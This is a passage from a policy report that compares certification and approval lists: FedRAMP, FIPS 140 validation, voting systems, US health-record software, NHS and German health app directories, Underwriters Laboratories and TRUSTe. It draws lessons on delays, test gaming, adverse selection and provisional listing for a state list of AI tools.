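Vendors also neglected their duties once they were on the list. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (June 2026) acknowledged that most had not been properly following long-standing rules on reporting security incidents. When the government issued an emergency order about compromised Cisco equipment in 2025, FedRAMP's messages did not reach some vendors because of badly maintained inboxes.

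FedRAMP responded by testing the inboxes every quarter. In March 2026 it wrote to all 635 listed services, and 80% replied, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). In July, when vendors first risked losing their listing, 99% replied. FedRAMP (2026) named the ten services that had not replied, including products from Accenture and Aruba Networks, and gave them two weeks to produce a plan or face removal. The threat of delisting seems to have worked, though practice and repeated reminders probably helped too, at least for a duty that takes vendors almost no effort and that FedRAMP can check by email.

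Removal from a list threatens vendors less if agencies buy unlisted products anyway, so even a mandatory list needs someone to check what agencies buy. In a 2019 survey of 24 agencies, GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* found that 15 did not always use FedRAMP. One of them used 90 unlisted services, and the other 14 used 157 in total. Nine agencies still reported unlisted services in the last quarter of 2022. Some had started using a service before FedRAMP existed, and others had needs that no listed service met. GAO partly blamed the Office of Management and Budget, which had not adequately monitored whether agencies complied.

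### FedRAMP 20x and the priority route for AI

In March 2025, GSA announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. Vendors no longer need a sponsor. They also write much less about their security and instead supply data on "Key Security Indicators", measures of results that software can check repeatedly. An early pilot produced 27 submissions and 13 authorisations by the end of September 2025. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reported that the submissions ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing". The largest group of submissions came from companies that sell compliance software, which suggests that companies already familiar with the approval process may be the first to use a new route.

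That August, GSA (2025) gave priority to AI services that offered conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service also needed proof that agencies wanted it, a place on the government's purchasing schedule for commercial suppliers, and the ability to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. These conditions favour companies already popular with agencies, and few services met them at first. In November, GSA (2025) described the AI search company Perplexity as one of only two AI services with priority status.

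Priority gave these companies a place in the next pilot, which admitted only AI services with priority, earlier participants that had passed, and a few critical tools, according to the *Phase 2 Recap* by FedRAMP (2026). The route still took longer than its two-month condition suggested. ChatGPT joined the priority list on 2 September 2025, according to FedRAMP's log of changes (FedRAMP 2026), but OpenAI (2026) did not announce its authorisation until 27 April 2026, almost eight months later. A government shutdown accounted for about six weeks of that time.

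FedRAMP opened 20x to all vendors in August 2026. On 29 October, Perplexity became the first to get a full Class C certification, the new name for a listing at the "moderate" security level, which covers most federal use. Fitzgerald (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x*, explains that ChatGPT's listing dates from the pilot, which had lighter requirements. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, counted seven full entry-level certifications in early November, 12 pilot listings at the low level, including Google's Gemini for Government, and about 14 pilot listings at the moderate level. Nearly 100 more products were in process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. The reform has so far produced fewer than 40 listings, on a list of more than 650 services.

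It is too early to know whether 20x will let in more small firms. It does remove one of the worst obstacles, the need for a sponsor, and Perplexity reached full certification before much larger rivals. Another obstacle, having to pay for a review before finding a customer, may also be shrinking. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs clarified in July 2026 that vendors do not need certification before they can win a cloud contract.

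The reform also shows how quickly a list's criteria can go out of date. In June 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency ordered agencies to prioritise security repairs by risk. FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most listed services relied on, which had met the old standard, were "insufficient". It brought forward its new rules on finding and fixing weaknesses by about six months, to 7 December 2026, and will delist services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027. FedRAMP could apply the new rules to services already listed, a power that North Carolina's law does not explicitly grant for its list of AI tools.

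None of these lists covers how an AI model behaves. FedRAMP reviews how a service protects government data, so a chatbot can pass even if it confidently gives wrong answers.

### FIPS 140 and the queue for encryption products

To get a FedRAMP listing, a vendor must also use encryption that meets a second federal standard, FIPS 140, which covers cryptographic modules (the hardware or software that encrypts data). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the programme that validates these modules with Canada, and publishes the list of those that have passed.

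An independent laboratory first tests the cryptographic module. The laboratory then pays NIST a fee, and the module waits until a reviewer is free, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. A module that passes goes on the Active list for five years, and agencies may buy it for any system. It then moves to a Historical list, and agencies may use it only in existing systems (NIST, 2022). The Historical list is useful because an agency doesn't have to remove a product on the day its active listing ends.

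The whole process can easily cost $200,000 or more and take 18 to 30 months, according to *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, by the market research firm ABI Research. The queue accounts for much of that time. NIST began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. By early 2024 only 19 had passed, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec.

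In September 2025 there were 236 modules in process. Lawlor (2025), in slides from a testing laboratory, estimated that the programme had about 15 staff and counted seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the queue would have taken more than five years. The programme planned to shorten reviews of some software modules and hoped to clear the queue by mid-2026. In May 2026 the programme was still working to reduce the backlog, according to *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026).

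NIST had already tried to shorten the queue. In 2024 it issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review and made them valid for two years instead of five. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the laboratory atsec, credited the programme with a "much improved" queue, but Lawlor thought it had not shortened waiting times significantly. The programme also meant that modules on the same list could have passed reviews of very different depth, and a buyer could tell them apart only by looking at the certificate.

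Few companies would write their own encryption modules even if no list existed, because the field is specialised and small mistakes can ruin the security of the whole product. But roughly 100 vendors had modules in laboratory testing in September 2025, so suppliers were not scarce. The delay happened because the certifier had too few reviewers.

The list may even have helped some small firms by creating a market for validated modules. SafeLogic, where Archer works, sells a module that other companies can build into their products, so a start-up can buy one instead of paying for its own validation. More products then depend on the same few modules, so a flaw in one would affect more products.

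### When the repaired version is not the listed one

A FIPS validation applies to a particular version of a module. Suppose a researcher finds a serious flaw in version 1.0, and the vendor fixes it within a week by releasing version 1.1. Until version 1.1 is validated, only version 1.0 has a valid listing, so an official who follows the rules literally will choose the version with the known flaw.

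This is more than a minor nuisance when vendors cannot get a quick re-review. Lawlor reported in 2025 that vendors could no longer submit revalidations under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, although modules validated under it were to stay on the Active list until September 2026. For about a year, a vendor that repaired one of these modules had to start again under FIPS 140-3, behind more than 200 others, to get the repaired version listed.

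Ordinary improvements are delayed in the same way. Version 1.26.0 of the programming language Go included a new cryptographic module. According to Geomys, the company handling the module's validation, it had finished functional testing by then but had not entered NIST's queue because it was waiting for a separate certificate. Developers could use the new module immediately, unless their customers required a validated one.

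This problem will be worse for AI tools, because vendors update them more often than encryption modules. An exception for urgent fixes would solve much of it, provided the list states that buyers may install a fix before it is re-reviewed. FedRAMP opened a consultation on its own rules for cryptographic modules in October 2026.

Defenders of FIPS 140 can fairly say that it requires product testing instead of relying on vendors' claims. The test record for Go's module alone has 3,366 rows. The list also forces out old products. Under NIST's timetable, agencies could no longer buy FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems after 21 September 2026. Because that deadline applied to sound and weak modules alike, it does not show how many bad products the list removed.

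### Certified voting systems

The US Election Assistance Commission keeps a list of certified voting systems, which independent laboratories test against federal guidelines. States choose whether to require certification. Three companies, Election Systems & Software, Dominion and Hart InterCivic, have long supplied most of the country's voting equipment.

Certification was slow from the start. The first system to complete the EAC's programme spent 17 months in evaluation, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009). Modified systems also need testing, so when ES&S changed a certified system in 2017, the new version went through its own test campaign before the EAC certified it (EAC, 2017). Retesting keeps the listing accurate, but it gives vendors a reason to hold changes back and submit them together.

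The guidelines aged even more than the equipment. In October 2017, the EAC certified a Unisyn voting system against guidelines written in 2005 (EAC, 2017). The commission did not adopt a second version, VVSG 2.0, until 2021. Hart InterCivic (2024) counted 53 major and 469 minor requirements in it, covering areas such as security, privacy and accessibility.

| Date | Step towards VVSG 2.0 | Months since adoption |
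|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | EAC adopts the new guidelines | 0 |
| November 2022 | First laboratory qualifies to test against them | 21 |
| November 2023 | EAC stops accepting new systems built to the old guidelines | 33 |
| July 2025 | First system passes | 53 |
| April 2026 | Six states have certified that system | 62 |

Hart InterCivic's *Voting System Providers Look to the Future as EAC Approves VVSG 2.0* (2021) gives the adoption date. A later Hart InterCivic announcement gives the date when the first system, the company's own Verity Vanguard, passed. The laboratory's date follows from the EAC's rule that the old guidelines close one year after the first laboratory qualifies. Ballotpedia's *Deprecation (migration) of Voluntary Voting Systems Guidelines 1.0 and 1.1, November 2023* describes this rule.

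The certification system caused the first 21 months of delay, because no laboratory was ready to run the test. The next 32 months are harder to attribute. Hart had to design and build a system to meet hundreds of new requirements, and the laboratory had to test it, probably for the first time. The EAC had warned that vendors would need time to develop new systems.

The changeover also favoured established vendors. From mid-November 2023, EAC (2023) accepted applications only for systems that met VVSG 2.0 or for limited maintenance changes to systems already certified. For almost 20 months, until the first system passed the new guidelines in July 2025, existing vendors could keep selling and maintaining their certified equipment, while newcomers that had missed the deadline had to meet the new standard. A state that replaces its criteria for AI tools could avoid this by keeping the old route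 open until a few products have passed the new one.

The list probably did not create the dominance of the three large companies, though, because smaller vendors have also got onto it. One of them, MicroVote, made the first certified system, and another, Unisyn, had seven certifications by late 2017, including modifications. Clear Ballot, a newer company, won its first certification for a complete system in 2018, according to EAC (2018).

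New vendors' main problem comes after federal certification. Counties buy voting equipment rarely and keep it for years, so a newcomer has few chances to make a sale. It also needs approval from individual states. Nine months after Hart InterCivic's system passed the federal tests, only six states had approved it (Hart InterCivic, 2026). Even without a federal list, a market this small would probably support only a handful of companies.

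If the EAC removes a system from its list, the manufacturer must stop calling it certified, and the commission immediately notifies election officials and the public, according to the EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The stronger argument for the list is that VVSG 2.0 gave Hart a reason to build a system to a stricter standard, which states can now buy. But the new guidelines have so far not removed the older systems they were meant to improve on from the market. Those systems kept their certifications, and the EAC said in 2023 that they remained secure.

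## Government lists of approved health software

The records of approved security and voting products show what a listing costs, but little about whether the products were any good. The evidence is better for health software, because outsiders checked listed products against the criteria. They found serious faults in products on two lists, one of American health-record software and one of British health apps. Unlike those two, a German list of health apps can admit a product before its maker has proved that it works, and removes it if the proof doesn't arrive in time.

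### How federal money made certification essential

Doctors and hospitals use electronic health records to store notes, order tests and prescribe drugs. A 2009 law offered payments to American hospitals and doctors who adopted certified software for these records. The government paid more than $30 billion, and over 95% of hospitals and almost 90% of clinics adopted the software, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*.

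The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs the certification programme and publishes the list of certified products. A vendor attests that its product meets the government's criteria, and an approved independent body then tests it. Certification is voluntary, but doctors who bought uncertified software could not collect the payment, so vendors had a strong reason to get certified. Texas uses the same kind of incentive, with far less money, when it pays school districts extra for approved textbooks.

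The programme probably did spread useful functions. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), ONC argued that recording patients' implants had become so well established that vendors would keep the function even if certification no longer required it. Removing it would cost them money and annoy their customers.

Customers can spot a missing function more easily than poor quality. Many customers bought commercial systems before vendors had fixed widely known problems, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption*. Some systems were hard to use, and some issued so many warnings that doctors ignored them. The programme paid doctors to use certified systems, but vendors earned nothing extra from it for greatly exceeding the criteria.

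### Typing in the answers

One certification test checked whether software could handle standard drug codes. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* describes how eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, allegedly passed it by typing the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software, instead of programming the software to retrieve any code from a complete database.

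The government also alleged that the software kept inaccurate logs of users' actions, sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug interactions, and did not reliably record orders for scans. It could not transfer patients' data to another vendor's system as the criteria required, which made it harder for unhappy customers to leave. The government said the company had concealed these failings from its certifier.

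The company and several employees settled in 2017 for $155 million, with no finding of liability. Ropes & Gray was sceptical of the case, writing in *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) that the allegations arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques". That may be a fair description of some of them, but a missed drug interaction can injure a patient.

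The case was brought by a whistleblower rather than the certifier: Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued on the government's behalf and received about $30 million of the settlement. The company also had to hire an independent organisation to assess its quality controls and report twice a year for five years. It had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software free, and let them move their data elsewhere without penalty.

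eClinicalWorks was not the only vendor accused of preparing its software for the test. Apathy, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Health Record Legal Settlements in the US*, found six vendors that had settled with the Justice Department, for a total of $379.8 million. Four had allegedly misrepresented their products to get them certified, three of them by typing in test answers. The three varied enormously in size. During the years in question, 35,451 clinicians reported using eClinicalWorks products for the payment programme, while only 39 reported using those of Viztek, the smallest vendor.

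Five of the six settlements involved alleged kickbacks, mostly payments to customers for promoting a product. Apathy and colleagues warned that kickbacks can create a market in which safety and usability don't affect what people buy. If that happened here, certification had failed to make vendors compete on safety, at least for these vendors' customers. But none of the vendors admitted wrongdoing, and the settlements cover only cases that prosecutors pursued, so we can't tell from them how common cheating was.

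Apathy and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy, which is to stop telling vendors exactly what the test will contain. Suppose a certifier draws 16 codes at random from a database of many thousands. Software that handles only 16 codes will almost certainly fail. Software that handles 90% of codes correctly will pass about 19% of the time (0.9^16), but software that handles 99% of them will still pass about 85% of the time. To catch that software reliably, the certifier needs a longer test. With 200 random codes, it would pass only about 13% of the time.

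An AI vendor can get the same result without typing in any answers, by training a chatbot on the published test questions until it handles them well. This can also happen by accident if the questions appear in text the vendor collected from the web. A state can publish the criteria and some sample questions, so that vendors know what to improve, but keep the actual test secret and change it regularly.

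### Weak usability tests and few checks after installation

Keeping a test secret helps little if the certifier accepts poor evidence. To be certified, vendors had to test how easily and safely users could perform tasks such as prescribing a drug, and report the results. In 2015 Ratwani and colleagues checked the published reports of 41 vendors with certified products against the requirements. Fourteen vendors had not stated which design process they used, although certification required them to. Twenty-six had tested their product on fewer than the recommended 15 people, and only nine had tested it on at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds.

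These figures show that a certifier can require a test without making sure that it is a good one, so a vendor could meet the requirements and still miss serious problems. They do not prove that the products were dangerous, because even a small test can find large problems. A later evaluation, summarised in *Unintended Consequences*, concluded that the required tests did not use representative samples or real clinical scenarios, and left out the changes that hospitals make when they set up the software.

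Checks after installation are important because a hospital can switch off warnings or rearrange a prescribing screen, so two hospitals may run very different versions of the same certified product. The programme required vendors to test their products in real use, but *Comparing the effectiveness* concludes that the checks after installation were "never effective".

In 2016, the government expanded ONC's powers so that it could review certified products directly, order vendors to correct faults, and suspend or terminate certifications, according to the Federal Register. The government also made more results from checks on certified products public. In 2022, Apathy and colleagues still called for more frequent checks.

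Customers could not easily fill the gap by sharing their experiences. *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* reports that many leading vendors restricted the publication of screenshots, which researchers need to explain usability problems. Vendors regard the screenshots as their intellectual property. One hospital's chief medical informatics officer said its vendor asked to approve every screenshot before publication. A state could avoid this problem by refusing to list any AI tool whose contract stops schools from publishing examples of its failures.

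### AI labels that lasted two years

In January 2025, certification began to cover the AI in health record systems. Many of these systems include tools that predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), vendors that supplied such tools had to give users 31 facts about each one. These included who had funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it worked, and how it would be maintained and monitored. Vendors also had to manage the tools' risks.

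The government proposed to drop both requirements within a year. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* says that ONC cited a lack of evidence that the labels, known as model cards, were useful in medical care. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria.

The final rule, published in October 2026, removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, but it dropped the AI requirements completely. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule kept 39 criteria intact, including basic requirements for privacy, security, usability and quality management. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the AI requirements will have lasted almost exactly two years.

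ONC's main argument was that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients. That is a weak reason to abolish the cards, though a good one for keeping them off doctors' screens. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. A buyer might read a card before signing a contract worth millions, and use it again if the tool performed worse than promised.

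ONC also argued that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for federal rules against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's reviews, and recommends that hospitals write the 31 facts into their contracts instead. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a rural clinic has much less bargaining power.

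The argument that vendors would keep implant records without a rule doesn't apply to the model cards, because customers notice when a function disappears but may never find out that a vendor has stopped monitoring its sepsis predictions.

In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC predicts that easier certification will bring in more vendors and give doctors more choice. This is plausible, because writing 31 facts about a tool costs a small firm about as much as a large one. The government estimates that the whole rule will save $108.1 million a year, and it values these savings at $1.55 billion in total by assuming they continue forever. The estimate doesn't show how much vendors will save on the AI requirements or how much hospitals will spend finding the same facts themselves.

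The cards had their own weakness because they relied on what vendors reported. A separate federal programme, WISeR, shows what the government can learn by checking AI in use. In this pilot, AI helps Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In its first three months, officials sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong refusals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. These findings became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

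### Apps approved on their developers' word

England's National Health Service (NHS) opened its Health Apps Library, an advisory list of apps for patients and the public on topics such as diabetes, weight loss and smoking, in March 2013. The NHS presented listed apps as clinically safe and compliant with data protection law.

Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, examined whether the apps deserved that description. They tested 79 of the 88 apps listed in the library in July 2013 and excluded the rest for reasons such as failure to start. Two researchers used the apps for six months, entering invented but realistic patient information. They worked through every button and menu, then kept using the apps to catch anything that happened only occasionally.

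The researchers copied everything the apps sent over their network, including encrypted messages, and examined the files left on the phones. They then checked each app's behavior against its privacy policy.

| What the researchers checked | Apps that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apps that sent identifying details: did they encrypt them? | 23 of 35 | 66% |
| Apps that sent health or other sensitive details: did they encrypt them? | 6 of 12 | 50% |
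| All apps: did they have any privacy policy? | 26 of 79 | 33% |
| Apps that sent data and had a policy: did the policy cover all the data sent? | 38 of 49 | 78% |

Four of the 79 apps sent identifying details and health information together without encryption, so anyone who intercepted the messages could have learned who the patient was and what was wrong. Two had faults in their online services that gave access to other users' data. None of the apps encrypted the information it stored on the phone, and 42 stored personal or sensitive details there.

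The researchers found no evidence of malice. No app sent data that its policy had explicitly promised not to send, although one that claimed to collect data anonymously used a fixed number that identified the device. Most of the faults looked careless, and a short technical test before listing could have caught them. The researchers needed six months to be thorough, but a reviewer can usually check in an afternoon whether an app encrypts a password.

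The NHS had not required such a test. It asked developers to declare whether their apps transmitted data and, if so, to prove that they had registered with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Registration commits a company to following data protection law but doesn't show that its software complies. About one in seven of the tested apps carried the NHS's own brand, so the problem was not only one of trusting outside companies.

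The researchers tested no unlisted apps, so the study cannot show whether listed apps were better or worse than unlisted ones. The researchers thought the listed apps seemed little better on privacy than ordinary apps in other studies. The study also cannot show when the faults appeared. Most of the apps were not first releases, so an update after approval could have introduced some of the faults. But a review based on declarations would probably have missed the faults whether they appeared before or after approval.

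The NHS was also slow to respond. The researchers finished testing in January 2014 and gave the library details of the vulnerabilities that November. According to *Assessment of the Data Sharing and Privacy Practices of Smartphone Apps*, the study appeared in September 2015 and the NHS closed the library the same year. Until then, patients could have relied on the NHS's approval. Another approval service had acted faster in late 2013, suspending its programme after some of its apps were found to send personal information without encryption.

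The NHS later opened a second library, but closed that too in 2021. By then it had introduced the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, a common set of questions about clinical safety, data protection, security, usability and whether a product works with other systems. NHS organisations use the questions when they buy software, and each decides whether the vendor's answers are good enough. There is no longer a national badge that could mislead patients, but different hospitals may have to review the same product, a duplication that lists are supposed to prevent.

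### Germany's provisional listings

Germany's directory of digital health applications (DiGA), which opened in 2020, can list apps temporarily before their makers have proved a benefit. Doctors can prescribe the listed apps, and the statutory health insurers, which cover almost nine in ten residents, must pay for them. A listing is therefore worth much more to a developer than a place in the NHS library was.

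The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, Germany's medicines regulator, has three months to decide on an application. An app can get a permanent listing if its maker already has good evidence that it benefits patients. The benefit can be medical, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in care, such as helping patients stick to their treatment.

A maker without that evidence can apply for a provisional listing. It must have early data that make a benefit plausible, and a plan from an independent scientific institution for a study comparing patients who use the app with patients who don't. The maker then has 12 months to produce the results, and the regulator can allow up to 12 more. The listing becomes permanent if the study shows a benefit; otherwise the app leaves the directory.

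The provisional route quickly became the normal one. By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted nearly 70 apps, and only about a dozen had a proven benefit when they were first listed. Several had been removed by then, some because their studies failed to show a benefit and others because their makers withdrew them.

A removal is evidence that the deadline is enforced. It also shows that insurers paid for an app whose benefit nobody could demonstrate, because they pay from the first day of a provisional listing. The maker largely sets the price itself for the first year. Provisional listing does let small firms earn money while they collect evidence. Suppose a study costs €1 million and an app sells for €500 per patient. A start-up with 2,000 patients during its provisional listing can pay for the study from sales, if it has other money for its running costs. Without provisional listing,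 it would have to raise the whole €1 million before it could sell to the insurers.

### Would a deadline work for AI tools?

Provisional listing deals well with the problem of vendors learning the test. A company can pass a test of 16 drug codes by entering those codes into its program, but it can't produce the recovery of several hundred patients that way. It can still choose a study design that favours its product, for example by comparing the app with no treatment or by relying on patients' own reports of how they feel. The regulator has to judge the study's design as well as its result.

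The German rules were weaker where they relied on makers' own statements. At first, makers showed that they met most of the privacy and security requirements by filling in a questionnaire, much as developers had made declarations to the NHS. Germany has since begun to require independent security certificates. Even with a deadline for evidence of benefit, apps need a separate technical test, because a study of whether an app relieves anxiety won't reveal that it sends passwords without encryption. The test should come first, because an insecure app could leak patients' records during the 12 months before a study ends.

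The deadline does guarantee at least one check after listing. It also puts the burden of proof on the vendor, because a provisional listing ends unless the vendor produces evidence. To remove an ordinary listed product, an agency usually has to find a fault and defend its decision. North Carolina's education department could use this method to avoid the awkwardness of removing a popular AI tool, if it announced the deadline when it listed the tool and schools' contracts allowed for it.

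Once an app has a permanent listing, however, the deadline no longer applies. German makers must report significant changes to the regulator, which is better than no rule but relies on makers to recognise and report them. A law passed in 2024 added continuous measurement of listed apps' performance and tied part of their price to the results. Every listing for an AI tool could expire after a year unless the vendor passed a new test.

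Evidence collected before a deadline is also much better at showing average benefits than rare harms. Suppose 20,000 pupils use a provisionally listed tutoring chatbot for a year, and it seriously harms one pupil in 100,000. The expected number of cases is 0.2, so there is about an 82% chance of no cases that year. Even if the chatbot were ten times as dangerous, the chance of no cases would be about 14%. A vendor could therefore meet its deadline with excellent test scores and no incidents even if its product was unsafe.

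Germany allows provisional listing only for some apps. When it opened the directory to medical devices in a higher risk class in 2024, it required their makers to prove a medical benefit before listing. A state could divide AI tools similarly. It could provisionally list a program that helps teachers draft worksheets, after a basic security test, and give the vendor a year to show that it saves time without adding errors. A chatbot that talks to children without an adult present should first have to pass secret tests of how it responds to distress, because a trial in schools would expose pupils to the danger and probably fail to measure it.

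## Private certification marks

A state that cannot run tests like these can rely on a private certifier, as ExcelinEd's model policy does by requiring a SOC 2 audit. Private marks have a mixed record. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical goods and fire equipment, built a mark that insurers, cities and shoppers came to rely on. TRUSTe, which sold a privacy seal to websites, gave it to a company whose advertising software was known to install itself without users' consent. Both depended on fees from the firms they judged, so those fees alone can't explain why one mark worked better.

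### How Underwriters Laboratories worked

In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair in buildings clad in flammable plaster and jute, with miles of new electrical wiring inside. Fire insurers had considered refusing to cover it. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, they brought in an engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect the wiring, and wrote the policies partly because of what he found. Insurers and some electrical manufacturers then backed Merrill's new laboratory. In its first official report, in March 1894, Merrill agreed with the maker of an asbestos paper that it was fireproof, but not that it was non-absorbent.

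The laboratory soon began publishing a list of approved electrical devices for insurers and city fire officers, and in 1906 it introduced a label for individual products. A manufacturer applied, described the device and sent samples. Engineers tried to make the samples fail, for example by heating and dropping safes or exposing roofing to flames and artificial gales. In 1916 a test took about a month on average, and about half the products passed. A council of outside experts with no commercial interest in the product had to approve the result.

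UL kept checking products after it approved them. Its inspectors visited the factory, compared the first batch with a handbook written for that product, and kept coming back. Its engineers retested appliances at least once a year. In larger regions, UL moved inspectors between routes so that familiarity wouldn't make them careless (Lytton 2014, *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*).

Insurers wanted these tests to be accurate because mistakes in either direction lost them money. If they treated a dangerous socket as safe, they paid for the fires, and if they treated a safe socket as dangerous, they charged too much and lost customers to better-informed rivals. The Cato Institute makes the same argument about insurance in general, saying that insurers that can offer cheaper cover will attract customers even if they require them to take costly precautions.

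UL separated financially from the insurers in 1916 or 1917 (accounts differ) and began to fund itself from manufacturers' fees, which were the same whether a product passed or failed. Insurers still had to pay for fire damage, and many would cover a building only if it used UL-approved materials. They could have stopped recognising the label if it had become unreliable. Manufacturers put the label on 50 million products in 1915 and 500 million in 1922.

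### Did the label make products safer?

UL certification probably improved safety, but nobody has measured by how much. Lytton, who defends private certification, concedes that the case for UL rests on "very general assessments" by historians. Cities also improved their building codes and fire services in the same decades, so a fall in fires would not show how much the label contributed.

There is some evidence that individual products changed. After early reports by Underwriters Laboratories (UL) criticised several fire sprinklers, their makers began to correct the faults. Manufacturers whose products failed could make small changes and pay for another test. These accounts come from UL itself, but it failed half of the products it tested, so it was clearly not selling automatic approval.

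The political scientist Ross Cheit studied safety standards written by UL and other organisations in the 1970s and 1980s. Lytton reports that Cheit found most of them reasonable, and the unreasonable ones more often too strict than too lax. This fits Leland's prediction about standards that an industry writes for itself. Some manufacturers complained that UL's standards were too high and favoured their competitors. But Cheit also thought some standards were too low because UL had invested too little in research. According to Brown University's summary of Cheit's book, governments were better placed to survey how products fared in use.

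Asbestos shows how a good test can miss a serious danger. UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. It resisted fire and, according to UL's history, saved many lives, but it also killed people who inhaled its fibres. Fire insurers had little reason to look for lung disease, because their policies did not cover it.

### A seal that attracted worse websites

TRUSTe began in the late 1990s with the support of well-known companies that preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A website that wanted the seal described its own privacy practices, agreed to accept complaints, and paid up to $7,999 a year. In its first ten years, TRUSTe revoked only two certifications. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

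Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether the sites with this seal deserved it. The study covered about half a million of the most visited websites and judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that checked websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address into each sign-up form, then counted the junk mail that arrived. It installed downloads on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-up advertisements and links to other bad sites.

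| | Sites with the TRUSTe seal | Sites without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal helps visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal (874 of 516,183), compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew these rates should therefore have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal.

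This is adverse selection, meaning the worst sellers are the most likely to apply. Most people will use a famous website without a seal, while a site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses has much more to gain from looking respectable. A demanding review would deter or reject such a site, but TRUSTe's review did neither because it relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves.

Edelman checked other explanations, such as that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites, which could fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than simple ones. But members still did worse in a comparison limited to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, and in one that adjusted for popularity and type of web address. The problem also seems to have grown. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. That comparison assumes that sites' behaviour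 hadn't changed, because Edelman had only recent data on it. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, probably because it covers all members, including less popular sites.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. The first point is fair, since TRUSTe had never promised that its members wouldn't send a lot of email. But visitors may have thought it had, and Edelman wanted to measure what they cared about. Harsh judgements would explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor was harsher on sites with the seal than on similar sites without it. The study disclosed that Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

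The study also looked at a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies. Applicants had to join a local bureau and go through a detailed evaluation. Only 3 of the seal's 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy. At the rate for other sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among the more complicated sites, Edelman's estimate for this seal was negative, though that could also be chance. The results are only weak evidence that the stricter review worked. The review was slow, and the seal attracted so few companies that the Bureau closed it to new applicants.

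### The reviews TRUSTe missed

TRUSTe promised to recertify its members every year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The company said that this was less than 10% of its scheduled reviews, and that the members concerned had multi-year contracts. Most of those contracts ran for two years, so TRUSTe had reviewed the members every other year, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), a copy of a news report.

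The FTC (2015) approved a final order that banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified companies. TRUSTe also paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each review it had failed to do. Consumer groups called the sum far too low to deter future violations. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC answered that the sum was a significant share of what clients had paid for those reviews. If so, each review brought in little money, and TRUSTe could not have afforded to examine clients very closely.

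The missed reviews can't explain Edelman's result, because most reviews took place, and a yearly check of what a company wrote about itself would still have missed much of what SiteAdvisor found.

### Why one mark worked better

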